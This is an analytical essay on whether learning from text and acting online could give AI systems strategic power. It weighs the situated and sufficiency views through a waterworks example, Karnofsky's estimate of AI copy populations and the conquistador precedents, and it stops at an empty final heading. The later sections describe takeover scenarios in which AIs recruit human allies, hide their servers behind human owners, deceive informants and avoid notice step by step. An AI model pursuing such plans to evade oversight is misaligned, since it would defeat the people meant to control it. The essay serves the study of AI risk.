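# Whether training on human text gives AI the local and practical knowledge that power requires

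## What the dispute is about and which kinds of knowledge it turns on

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text. Developers increasingly equip them to browse the web, run software, send messages and spend money. Researchers disagree about how much power such a system could gain, and specifically about whether learning from human writing and being able to act online are enough for strategic leverage, which here means the ability to change large outcomes against the resistance of other capable actors. Taking over a large company despite its directors' objections would be an example, but passing even a very hard medical examination would not, because nobody is trying to prevent it.

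There are three positions in the dispute. The situated view holds that intelligence gives power only when it fits a body, a place and a society, so text alone is not enough to make an AI powerful. The AI researcher François Chollet has defended this view in an essay against the idea of an "intelligence explosion". The sufficiency view holds that knowledge from text plus access to networks is enough for an AI to gain strategic leverage and acquire whatever else it needs. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) defended an early form of this view. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the cultural-technology view, which holds that large models are tools for passing on human culture, so the power lies with the people and institutions that use them.

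### How a language model learns, and what makes it an agent

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, with a number (the "weight") for the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples and train it to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. As Farrell and colleagues explain, the model breaks text into words and estimates how probable long sequences of words are, which allows it to predict the words that come next. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. The network thus acquires whatever helps it predict text about grammar, contract law or plumbing, without anyone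 programming in the rules.

In a second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, and, in mathematics and programming, reward correct answers. "Trained on text" is therefore a simplification. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists several forms of experience from which AI systems learn: "human cultural traces" such as texts, images and code, interaction with the digital and physical world, and simulation. The cultural traces supply the base, and much of the dispute is about how much local and practical knowledge that base provides.

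The text that models learn from also goes out of date. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), note that the leading language models cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals. Developers partly make up for this by connecting a finished model to databases of recent facts.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using software, money or messages. The United Nations panel similarly defines it as a system that can "plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals" with the tools it has. A language model on its own only produces output. Additional software, known as scaffolding, turns that output into actions and gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. After a user states a goal, the model drafts a plan and calls a tool. The scaffolding returns the result, and the model decides on the next step.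 One example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is Manus, which can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

Whether an AI has tools matters a good deal to the question of power. A model without tools has only what it learned in training and what its user types in. An agent can also write to a supplier, query a live database, or try something and see whether it works. The absence of a fact from the training text is therefore not enough to show that an agent cannot find it out.

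### Knowledge people cannot tell, and knowledge few people have

Two older ideas run through the debate, and writers often blur them.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle without being able to say how he kept his balance, and could keep riding even if his theory of it was quite wrong. He explained that a skilled person relies on many small movements or clues while attending to something else, such as the ride or a patient. Focusing on these details disrupts the performance. In Polanyi's account, the lists of symptoms in medical textbooks are useless until students have learned to apply them at the bedside.

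Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. In his view, instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort of his own, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not say. Polanyi allowed that studies of motion can put part of a skill into words by identifying some of its muscular acts, though he thought such studies always incomplete. His claim is about what a skilled person can state. Whether a learner could recover the rest from a very large number of written traces is a separate question, which he had no reason to consider in 1962.

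Local knowledge consists of facts about particular circumstances, often short-lived and known only to people on the spot. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called it "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" and built an argument against central planning around it. One of his examples is the shipper who earns a living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers, cargo ships that sail without a fixed route. The shipper could say in one sentence that a ship's hold is half empty, and anyone who heard this in time could use it. But few people know it, and the fact is worthless once the ship has sailed.

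A language model therefore faces two obstacles. The people who wrote its training text may have been unable to put their tacit knowledge into words. They could have written down their local knowledge, but they usually had no reason to, and the record would have been out of date before training began.

### Four things an actor may lack

For judging claims about AI and power it helps to sort what an actor may lack by how the actor could get it:

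1. Knowledge that people have written down and that is in the training data.
2. Knowledge that someone could record, but that nobody has recorded or that its holders keep private.
3. Knowledge that an actor can obtain only by asking, looking or trying.
4. Standing, meaning a position that others recognise, such as legal authority, ownership, a good name or membership. Standing is not knowledge at all.

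Tacit knowledge isn't listed separately because it includes more than one of the kinds on the list. Some of a craftsman's skill could be recorded if anyone made the effort, but a learner can acquire other parts only by trying.

Suppose a pump fails at a small town's waterworks, and the town gives an AI agent the job of getting it replaced. Such failures are common, and public records from several towns show what the job involves.

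A fair amount of this knowledge is in print. Engineering textbooks explain how to choose a pump for a given flow and height of lift, and why a motor can run while no water moves. The governing rules are usually public too. For example, state rules require Rochelle, Illinois, to meet demand even with its largest well out of service, according to Super Hits 93.5's *Rochelle Council Waives Bidding for Emergency Well 12 Repair* (2026). A model may well have learned all this, but its presence in the training data doesn't guarantee that. As Farrell and Shalizi point out, training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations. A model is therefore more likely to know general hydraulics than one state's rule on reserve capacity.

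The operator also knows things about this particular plant, such as which model of pump is in the well, who serviced it last, and which valve needs to be closed first. All of this could go into a file, but often nobody has made one, or it sits on a computer in the town office. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers small water systems a spreadsheet, the Knowledge Retention Tool, in which operators can record what a new or contract operator would need to run the system. The agency designed it to help with staff changes, which suggests that much of this information otherwise leaves with the person who holds it. Codification means turning what people know into records that others can copy and use elsewhere. Where a town has done this, an agent with access to the file could read it in seconds.

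No file, though, contains a pump's current condition until someone has observed it. Schweizer's *Royal City waives bid process for pump repairs* (2021) reports that when a well failed in Royal City, Washington, the public works director said the pump ran but moved no water. In Rochelle, a contractor pulled the equipment out of the ground the day after the failure and inspected it in a workshop. Someone also has to supply prices and delivery dates. The Municipality of East Hants' *Raw Water Pump Replacement* (2026) mentions an alternative vendor in Alberta that replied to the staff's inquiry but gave no price or options. The City of West Plains' *Req. To Purch. WWTP Sludge Return Pump* (2026) gives a wait of 16 to 18 weeks for a replacement pump at a wastewater plant in Missouri. A second pump failed before the replacement arrived, leaving only one of three working and making it worth paying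 more for faster delivery.

Some of these facts may not exist until somebody asks. Kiesling, an economist who writes on Hayek, argues in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* that part of the knowledge behind economic decisions arises only when a person faces an actual choice. Her example is what someone would pay for a can of sparkling water, which depends on whether they are at an airport or have just walked five miles in the heat. A supplier's price for a rush order is plausibly similar, since it may not exist until a customer with a dry well calls. An agent with email and a phone line could ask many of these questions, but it would need a person on site or instruments already installed to see inside the pump.

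Finally, someone must have the authority to approve the work. The Royal City council passed an ordinance that declared an emergency and authorised the mayor to approve a repair contract without competitive bids. Newton County Appeal's *Decatur declares emergency water system fix* reports that Decatur's board of aldermen did much the same for a $24,000 repair after a pump shaft broke. In West Plains, the extra cost of fast delivery pushed the purchase over the limit that requires council approval. East Hants staff asked their council for $65,000 from reserves. Even a perfect understanding of pumps doesn't give anyone these powers or supply the money. The Town of Dutton's *Weekly Water Pump Project Update* (2026) describes a town that has engineers and knows it needs new pumps, but is still looking for funds. It had applied for a $30,000 grant, had no answer, and in the meantime allowed residents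 to water gardens and flowers only by hand.

### Why "situated" knowledge needs two kinds of evidence

When writers call useful knowledge "situated", they often mean both an actor's standing with other people and facts that the actor can get only by asking, looking or trying. Hayek combines the two when he writes that the person on the spot has unique information, which others can use only if they leave the decisions to that person or act with his "active coöperation". Whether the person knows something is a separate question from whether his consent is needed. An estate agent, another of Hayek's examples, may know that a house is about to come on the market, and the owner may also trust him to sell it. He could text the information to someone else, but he couldn't pass on the owner's trust that way.

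Someone can have the knowledge to make a decision without the authority to make it, or the reverse. The staff in West Plains knew about the failed pumps and the delivery times but could not approve the purchase. The council could approve it but relied on the staff to learn that anything was wrong. An AI agent might learn everything about the plant within a week and still have no authority to sign, or a careless town might give it that authority before it had found out which pump to buy.

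To find out whether an AI can obtain local facts, a researcher can place an agent in an unfamiliar organisation, let it ask questions and try things, and measure its errors and how long it takes to learn what an experienced insider knows. Evidence about standing has to come instead from how other people act: whether banks open accounts for the AI, courts enforce its contracts and officials accept its instructions, or whether people who already have standing will use it on the AI's behalf. Better models or more sensors might improve a poor result on local facts, but a refusal to recognise an AI's authority might persist however capable the model became, or end immediately if a legislature or company board decided otherwise.

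In the waterworks case, everyone in the town wants the water back. Strategic leverage involves opponents, who can withhold facts, give false answers and withdraw any authority they have granted, so an agent that could manage the pump might still fail badly against them. But an actor seeking leverage can choose its target, while the town's agent has to fix this pump. The actor could look for openings where the relevant facts are already in digital form and where the other side asks few questions about who is giving the orders.

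## The case that power needs knowledge and position that text does not give

Writers who defend the situated view give several reasons why a very intelligent AI might still be weak, and these reasons support three different claims. The text claim is that human writing leaves out much of the knowledge an actor needs to get things done. The speed claim is that an AI could not acquire the missing knowledge quickly, because that takes experiments and experience. The standing claim is that even an actor who knew everything relevant would have no power without standing, which includes ownership of the resources it needs.

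Each claim could be true without the others. For example, if an AI agent could find out within a week whatever its training had left out, the claim about text would be true, but the missing knowledge would hardly limit the agent's power.

### Chollet on the mind as one part of a system

Chollet's *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues against a scenario in which developers build a "seed AI" slightly better than humans at solving problems, it designs a better AI, and repeating this step soon leaves human intelligence far behind. In passages that MIRI quotes in its reply, Chollet objects that the scenario treats the mind as a "brain in jar" that someone could make ever more intelligent whatever its situation. In *François Chollet*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he again said that intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, and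 that without all three there is nothing to define, although people talk about intelligence as if it were like the height of a building.

His argument starts from the idea that every mind is specialised. He imagines putting a new human brain into the body of an octopus on the sea floor, and doubts that it would survive more than a few days. Human brains come with built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He adds that children who grow up in the wild, outside human culture, can no longer learn language when they return, though he concedes that the evidence is scarce.

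Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin flips. Each run of nine flips is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another, so any rule for guessing the tenth flip from the first nine is right for exactly 512 sequences. But this average weights every sequence equally, and most sequences have no pattern, whereas the real world has many patterns that a learner can use. The theorem is weak support for any practical limit on AI, and Chollet's case doesn't depend on it.

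Chollet argues more persuasively that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain. Someone who takes notes or writes a computer program moves part of their thinking into the world, and books, language, the internet and other people hold far more of it. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of perhaps 5,000 words and never have seen writing. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. In his account, civilisation solves the largest problems, using many brains together with their books, computers and institutions.

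Chollet concludes from this that people's environment, not their brains, currently limits what they achieve. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he gave the example of Einstein, a genius who might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met a big problem at the right time. Many people today are probably as clever but never meet such a problem. Chollet infers that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary person. If brains were the limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional control over their surroundings.

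In the last step of his argument, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves but expects each improvement to expose a new bottleneck elsewhere. His test case is science, which produces better instruments and computers that in turn help scientists. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. As Chollet describes the result, the ratings stayed roughly flat in physics, biology and medicine, while the resources science consumed grew exponentially.

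The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, accepts about half of this. He agrees that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, citing William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who spent his adult life in obscurity. But he thinks science has been accelerating because people use its results to make more science. Nielsen's ratings are some evidence against this, but they cover a period when human researchers did nearly all the work, so they can't show what happens once machines do much of it. The comparison with clever people is also limited as evidence about AI because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's reply, an AI might differ from all humans far more than they differ from one another.

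Of the three claims, Chollet's 2017 essay mainly supports the speed claim. It only partly supports the text claim, because he lists books and the internet among the places where intelligence is stored, and language models learn from both. He was arguing about improving a brain without changing its surroundings. Training on a large share of the web gives a model some of those surroundings, but not a body or the living people who might bring it a problem worth solving.

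In a more recent post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work eventually changes very little. A learner converts experience, so on this account even a perfect learner would have to wait for experience to come in. Towell accepts that intelligence is nothing like height but thinks the rest of the post is mostly wrong.

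### Lee on why the world is not a chess game

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued for the situated view since at least 2014, when he gave five reasons in Vox why machines would not rule the world. The first, according to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), was that genuine intelligence takes more than computing power. His later case relies much less on doubts about what machines can do. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that people who think superhuman AI is too far off to worry about are too complacent. But he disputes that such a system would gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone.

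Yudkowsky and Soares often compare a contest between humans and a superintelligent AI to playing chess against a computer. Lee replies that raw intelligence counts for more in chess than it does elsewhere, because both players see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for a computer to search many moves ahead. The players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A general knows much less about the other side than a chess player does, and may command a far smaller army than the enemy's.

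Lee argues that some systems are too complicated for anyone to predict, however clever. He takes the idea from the book he is reviewing, which argues that nobody could have deduced the peacock's tail from the principle of natural selection, and that engineers likewise cannot predict what they will get when they train an AI. Yet the book's guess is that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Lee thinks the AI would face the same unpredictability. It would have to grow its organisms and see what happened, which is slow and often goes wrong. He expects battles, elections and cultural change to be unpredictable in the same way.

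This is the most concrete version of the speed claim, but Lee doesn't estimate how slow the process would be. He accepts that smarter people think of better experiments. An AI that needed a tenth as many trials as human biologists, and could run hundreds at once, would still depend on experiments but might finish in months what now takes decades. The remaining delay probably varies by field. It takes five years to measure a drug's effect over five years, but a test of an advertisement's wording may take less than a day.

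Lee's point about resources supports the claim about standing. Governments and large companies already control most of the resources an AI would need to take over, and they would not want to give them up. He notes that in the Second World War, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained significant political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could enrich uranium and intercept messages on a huge scale, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge of people who were better at physics and mathematics than they were.

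These cases show that brilliance does not automatically bring power. They are weaker evidence about an actor that wants power, because Fermi and Turing were not trying to take power from their governments. A better test would be a brilliant person who started with few resources and tried to take power against opposition.

Getting resources also brings an actor into contact with officials. A commenter on Lee's review asked whether a superintelligent AI could manage with existing energy supplies. The commenter suggested that if it needed another 100 gigawatts, it might spend a decade fighting the planning and licensing system, as human developers of data centres do. Applying for permission would also reveal that someone intended to build, which would be a problem for a builder trying to stay unnoticed.

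Lee also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any of the three claims. A person playing chess against a computer can run a copy of the same program and follow its advice, and should win about half the time. He expects rival laboratories to match any leading AI within months, so humans would face the best AI with help from the second best. That seems right if the gap between laboratories stays small and the other AIs do what their users ask. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute at least the second condition, because they think nobody knows how to make such systems reliably follow instructions.

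### Capability, power and the limits outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most general version of the claim that power needs position in their essay AI as Normal Technology. They think the word "intelligence" obscures the difference between capability, which is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say this distinction answers the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI.

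The essay includes a diagram of two ways rising capability could lead to a loss of human control. As dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who expect superintelligence assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, so they focus on controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation, which can determine how much power a capable system gets.

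In a later guide to the essay, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Benefits and harms come when organisations put AI to use, which requires products, trained users and often changes in law or in how a company works. For example, air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not upgrading it are obvious. Better software alone would not fix this, because the obstacle is getting many organisations to change together.

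Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept the standing claim and a version of the speed claim in which institutions rather than learning cause the delay. Their argument depends much less on the text claim, because they expect the limits to hold even as capabilities advance rapidly.

They call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, writing that the limits on AI's power are outside the system "and should be". If companies gave AI agents control of bank accounts and let them sign contracts without review, some of those limits would disappear, and distinguishing capability from power would not restore them. The two authors also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

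In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) focuses almost entirely on the claim that power needs position. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. In his view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

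Patel argues that developers mostly train models on tasks such as programming, and that success at those tasks has little to do with power. He doesn't deny that an AI could have a politician's skills. A reader replied that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This weakens the comparison with human scientists, who usually have only some of these abilities, but the reader doesn't explain why anyone would obey the copies.

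Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". Such firms would have owners, customers and legal rights, so the AI running them would have standing, or could at least use someone else's. One can therefore accept that power requires standing and still expect AI to become very powerful.

### What would refute each claim

A direct test of the text claim would compare experienced workers with a model that has no tools, on the workers' tacit knowledge and on local facts about their workplace. If the model did as well as the workers, the claim would be false. None of these authors relies mainly on this claim. Chollet comes closest, but Polanyi and Hayek support it better than he does.

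Testing the claim about speed requires measuring how long agents take to learn. The claim would fail if agents in unfamiliar organisations regularly reached the level of experienced insiders within days, without a simulator to practise in first. Lee's version would fail if an AI's designs for new organisms worked after very few trials. The most damaging result for Chollet's argument would be a large rise in the rate of important discoveries that came from better AI alone, without matching growth in laboratories, equipment or staff.

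The claim that power requires standing is harder to test, because its defenders can always reinterpret a counterexample. Suppose an unknown actor earned money online, hired people and then changed a government's policy despite opposition. A defender could say that the actor succeeded because the money and employees had given it standing. The claim can be tested only if its defenders hold that standing is hard to get, so that an AI could not earn enough of it, or borrow it from people who have it, before opponents stopped the AI. The same case would then be strong evidence against the claim.

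Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters because an actor with no authority of its own might still get a great deal done by persuading people who have it, such as a mayor or a bank manager. If AI were much better at such persuasion than any human, it would still need the signatures of the officials in Lee's world, but their power to refuse would protect them much less.

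## The case that text and network access are enough

In the strongest form of the sufficiency view, training text leaves gaps, but a capable AI with a network connection can fill them by asking people, paying them and trying things out, much as a competent newcomer soon learns their way around a city.

### Stored culture as a starting point

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses the board game Go as his main example. Human players grow up with records of past games and with masters who beat them. Even a very talented person who had to work out the whole game alone would lose to a professional of the lowest rank. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first got this inherited knowledge from a large collection of recorded games, without growing up among players. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and was far above human level after playing against itself for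 three days.

AlphaGo resembles a language model because it began with what people had recorded, while AlphaGo Zero shows that a learner may not need human culture if it can practise enough. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake people in the same way at reasoning, or at learning from online papers and databases. He adds that human civilisation also taught itself, without outside help.

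Neither program had to deal with anything like a town or a ministry. The record of a Go game lists every move, and nothing off the board affects the result. The minutes of a town council may record that it waived competitive bidding, but not the phone calls that settled the matter beforehand. Practice is also much easier in Go. The rules never change, a program can play both sides for the cost of electricity, and the final position shows who won. Nobody can give a program the complete rules of a ministry, where officials change jobs and remember earlier clumsy requests. An agent could rehearse with simulated officials, but the rehearsal would be only as good as the agent's knowledge of the real ones. Civilisation did teach itself, but over thousands of years.

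Go is therefore good evidence that records can replace teachers, but much weaker evidence that an AI could practise quickly where each attempt involves real people.

### How much experience a newcomer needs

Chollet argued that a general learner always needs experience of the particular problem it faces. Yudkowsky agrees, but points out that it may not need much. If an AI takes three days to learn to control an octopus's body, it hardly matters that it had to learn.

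He illustrates this with a biased coin. Suppose an insider knows that the coin lands heads 73% of the time, while a newcomer knows nothing about it and uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

The estimate is 1/2 before any flips. After a typical dozen flips, with nine heads, it is 10/14, or about 0.71. After 200 flips with 146 heads, it is 147/202, or about 0.73. If both players always call the side they think is more likely, and the newcomer guesses at random when undecided, the newcomer makes on average about one more wrong call than the insider, however long the game lasts.

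Local experience can even get in the way. Yudkowsky also imagines a learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so it estimates the chance of heads at 0.73. If the coin really lands heads only 7% of the time, a thousand more flips with 70 heads lower that estimate to 0.13, while a newcomer who saw only those thousand flips would estimate 0.07. Someone with long experience of an office that has just reorganised may likewise adjust more slowly than a newcomer.

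Yudkowsky claims that the newcomer loses little unless the first coin flips are very important to its survival. For an actor seeking strategic leverage, they often would be. One extra mistake is trivial in a long guessing game, but a payment that alarms a bank or a message to an official who reports it could end the actor's attempt. Unlike a coin, opponents can also change their behaviour once they notice that somebody is studying them.

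The example also leaves out Lee's point that trials can be slow, since a dozen annual budgets take twelve years. The newcomer must also be able to recognise the kind of pattern it faces. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads and never predicts the sequence, which a person would soon spot. Yudkowsky doesn't expect results to speed up as much as thinking does. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who still have to wait for computer experiments, and suggests that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. That would still be an enormous change, but the estimate is for a field where most experiments run on computers.

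### A population that acts only through the internet

Yudkowsky imagines a machine that thinks far better than any human. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doesn't assume this in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposes that AI systems are about as capable as skilled people and, for the sake of argument, that they work together to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. If that would worry us, he argues, a large population of AIs without bodies should too.

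Karnofsky estimates how many copies of an AI system could run by dividing the computing power needed to train it by the power needed to run one copy. The system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing ones that fit an early arrival of such AI, around 2036. Training the system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a combined 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which could raise their number into the billions.

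The result depends heavily on both inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. With the central figure and the same training run, the number of copies falls to about 30 million, still far more than the number of people any company employs. He notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give a higher total.

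Such numbers would help with local knowledge. Hundreds of millions of agents could study every town, port and ministry at once and pool what they found. But copies of one model all start with the same gaps, and adding more copies doesn't make a supplier respond faster. Large groups can also be inefficient. Yudkowsky mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players, led by four chess masters, who coordinated in an online forum. He blames the group's inefficiency on the slowness of human speech. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could coordinate by email, which might not be much better, though copies of the same model could probably find a faster way.

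Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He adds that customers can rent servers without appearing in person, and that an ally could buy or rent a building for the AIs' computers. The building would officially belong to a human, so the authorities would find it hard to detect what the AIs were doing. An ally could also apply for the energy permits that one of Lee's readers expected to delay an AI by a decade.

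Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative and offers them as illustrations of how such a population might avoid being shut down. We can't tell from his estimate of the population how many people would act for an AI in this way, or how long they would keep it secret. AIs might also have an advantage over the people on the other planet, because an AI could pose as an ordinary customer wherever nobody checked, whereas everyone on Earth would know when those people were writing to them.

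### Three conquests by small forces

Some outsiders in history have gained great power despite arriving with few people and little local knowledge. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) discusses three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*.

| Commander | Campaign | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at landing | Captured Tenochtitlan, capital of an empire of several million |
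| Francisco Pizarro | Peru, from 1532 | 168 Spanish soldiers | Seized the Inca emperor; Spain dominated the region by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 Europeans | Captured strategic ports, but no whole empire |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, even if it knows very little about the place when it starts. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire and had to learn the rest on the way. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country much better than he did.

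A few local facts, learned from a few people, were enough for Cortés to choose a plan. According to the historian Camilla Townsend in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), he quickly learned from his translators that the Aztec army was the strongest in the land, that other cities paid tribute under threat of attack, and that his best strategy was to turn those cities against their overlords.

The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, had far more local information. Court painters recorded how many men, horses and boats had landed, and messengers followed the Spaniards from town to town. But when he asked priests and sages who the strangers were, they found nothing in their libraries. Educated Europeans had been able to read a printed collection of reports about the Americas since 1511. This supports the sufficiency view, because broad knowledge and a few local facts learned from others did better than detailed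 knowledge of one region. However, reading may have contributed little to the conquest of Peru, since Pizarro was illiterate.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors.

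### What historians make of these cases

One objection is that the Spaniards had better weapons, and an AI with only a network connection would have none. Townsend agrees that Cortés could not have won without allies, but thinks technology allowed him to keep them. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, fought him at first and made peace after he had burned more than ten of their villages. Other allies withdrew after a serious Spanish defeat. In Cortés's account, they came back once a ship had brought more powder and crossbows. Townsend also thinks that this expedition, or another soon after it, was bound to win.

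The political scientist Jason Sharman gives weapons much less weight. In *Myths of military revolution* he argues that the innovations that changed warfare in Europe played no part in its early overseas expeditions. He explains European expansion by local support and, above all, by deference to powerful non-Western states. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* summarises Sharman's later book as saying that Europeans created notable land empires only in the Americas, and mostly held small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia. Afonso could succeed with a small force partly because he wanted ports. An AI might likewise gain a good deal by controlling a few important points, though this would fall far short of defeating everyone.

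Critics of Kokotajlo's essay also pointed to disease. He first accepted a caveat that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. The caveat still seems sensible. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that the historian Matthew Restall attributes the Aztecs' defeat to contagious disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Afonso had neither to help him, but he took much less territory.

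Historians have changed their account of the allies most of all. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards to advance their own political goals. Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" focuses too much on the Spaniards, because local leaders often initiated the alliances. The Kaqchikels of Guatemala fought alongside the conquistador Pedro de Alvarado and later rose against him.

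This objection weakens the sufficiency view less than it first seems to. An AI's human partners could also have their own aims and believe that they were using it. The Tlaxcalans correctly expected the Spaniards to help them bring down Tenochtitlan, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties. Power that depends on partners is still less secure than an army of one's own, because partners can withdraw their support, as the Kaqchikel did when they revolted.

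Other parts of the record are less favourable to the case. The Spaniards forced many people to interpret for them, including Malintzin, the enslaved teenager on whom Cortés relied. An AI could pay, deceive or threaten an informant online, but it could not hold one captive without help from people or machines on site. Pizarro and Cortés also arrived with some standing because they claimed to represent a powerful king, which Kokotajlo concedes may have been crucial in getting them an audience.

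Kokotajlo denies that he chose only successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and both fell. But he also estimated in his talk that perhaps six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Alvarado, an experienced commander, led an expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534. A great many people died crossing the snowbound Andes, and the venture was ruined because Alvarado didn't know that another Spaniard, Diego de Almagro, had already arrived and founded Santiago de Quito.

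Kokotajlo's own explanation of the conquests also supports the situated view, because he suspects that the conquistadors were better at strategy and diplomacy thanks to practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for such experience in an AI, but the conquests can't confirm this, because the conquistadors had the experience.

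### What the view has to show

Anyone who argues that text and network access are enough needs to show that an AI could buy, borrow or learn the knowledge and standing it lacks before its opponents stop it. Cortés had time to do this because the Aztecs let him stay. Townsend argues that he probably spent about five months in Tenochtitlan as a guest, consulting mapmakers and sending men to look at nearby towns, and did not arrest Moctezuma on arrival, though he later claimed he had. The Spaniards depended on their hosts for food throughout those months, and when the people of the city later stopped feeding them, the horses ate the straw mats off the floors.

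An AI would need a similar period in which people tolerated or failed to notice it. The length of that period would depend on what the AI lacked. To buy a local fact, it would need a willing seller and a way to check the answer. To rely on someone else's authority, it would need a partner who kept that authority long enough, such as a mayor whose council didn't overrule him. To learn by trial and error, it would need to make mistakes that did it little harm and didn't expose it.

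A plan may also need many of these things, one after another. If it had ten steps, and each independently had a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan would go unnoticed only about 35% of the time. Many copies of the AI could make many attempts, which would improve the odds if each failure was mistaken for ordinary fraud or a software fault. But later attempts would be harder if the first failure made every bank and government more alert.

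## The case that models store culture while institutions hold the power

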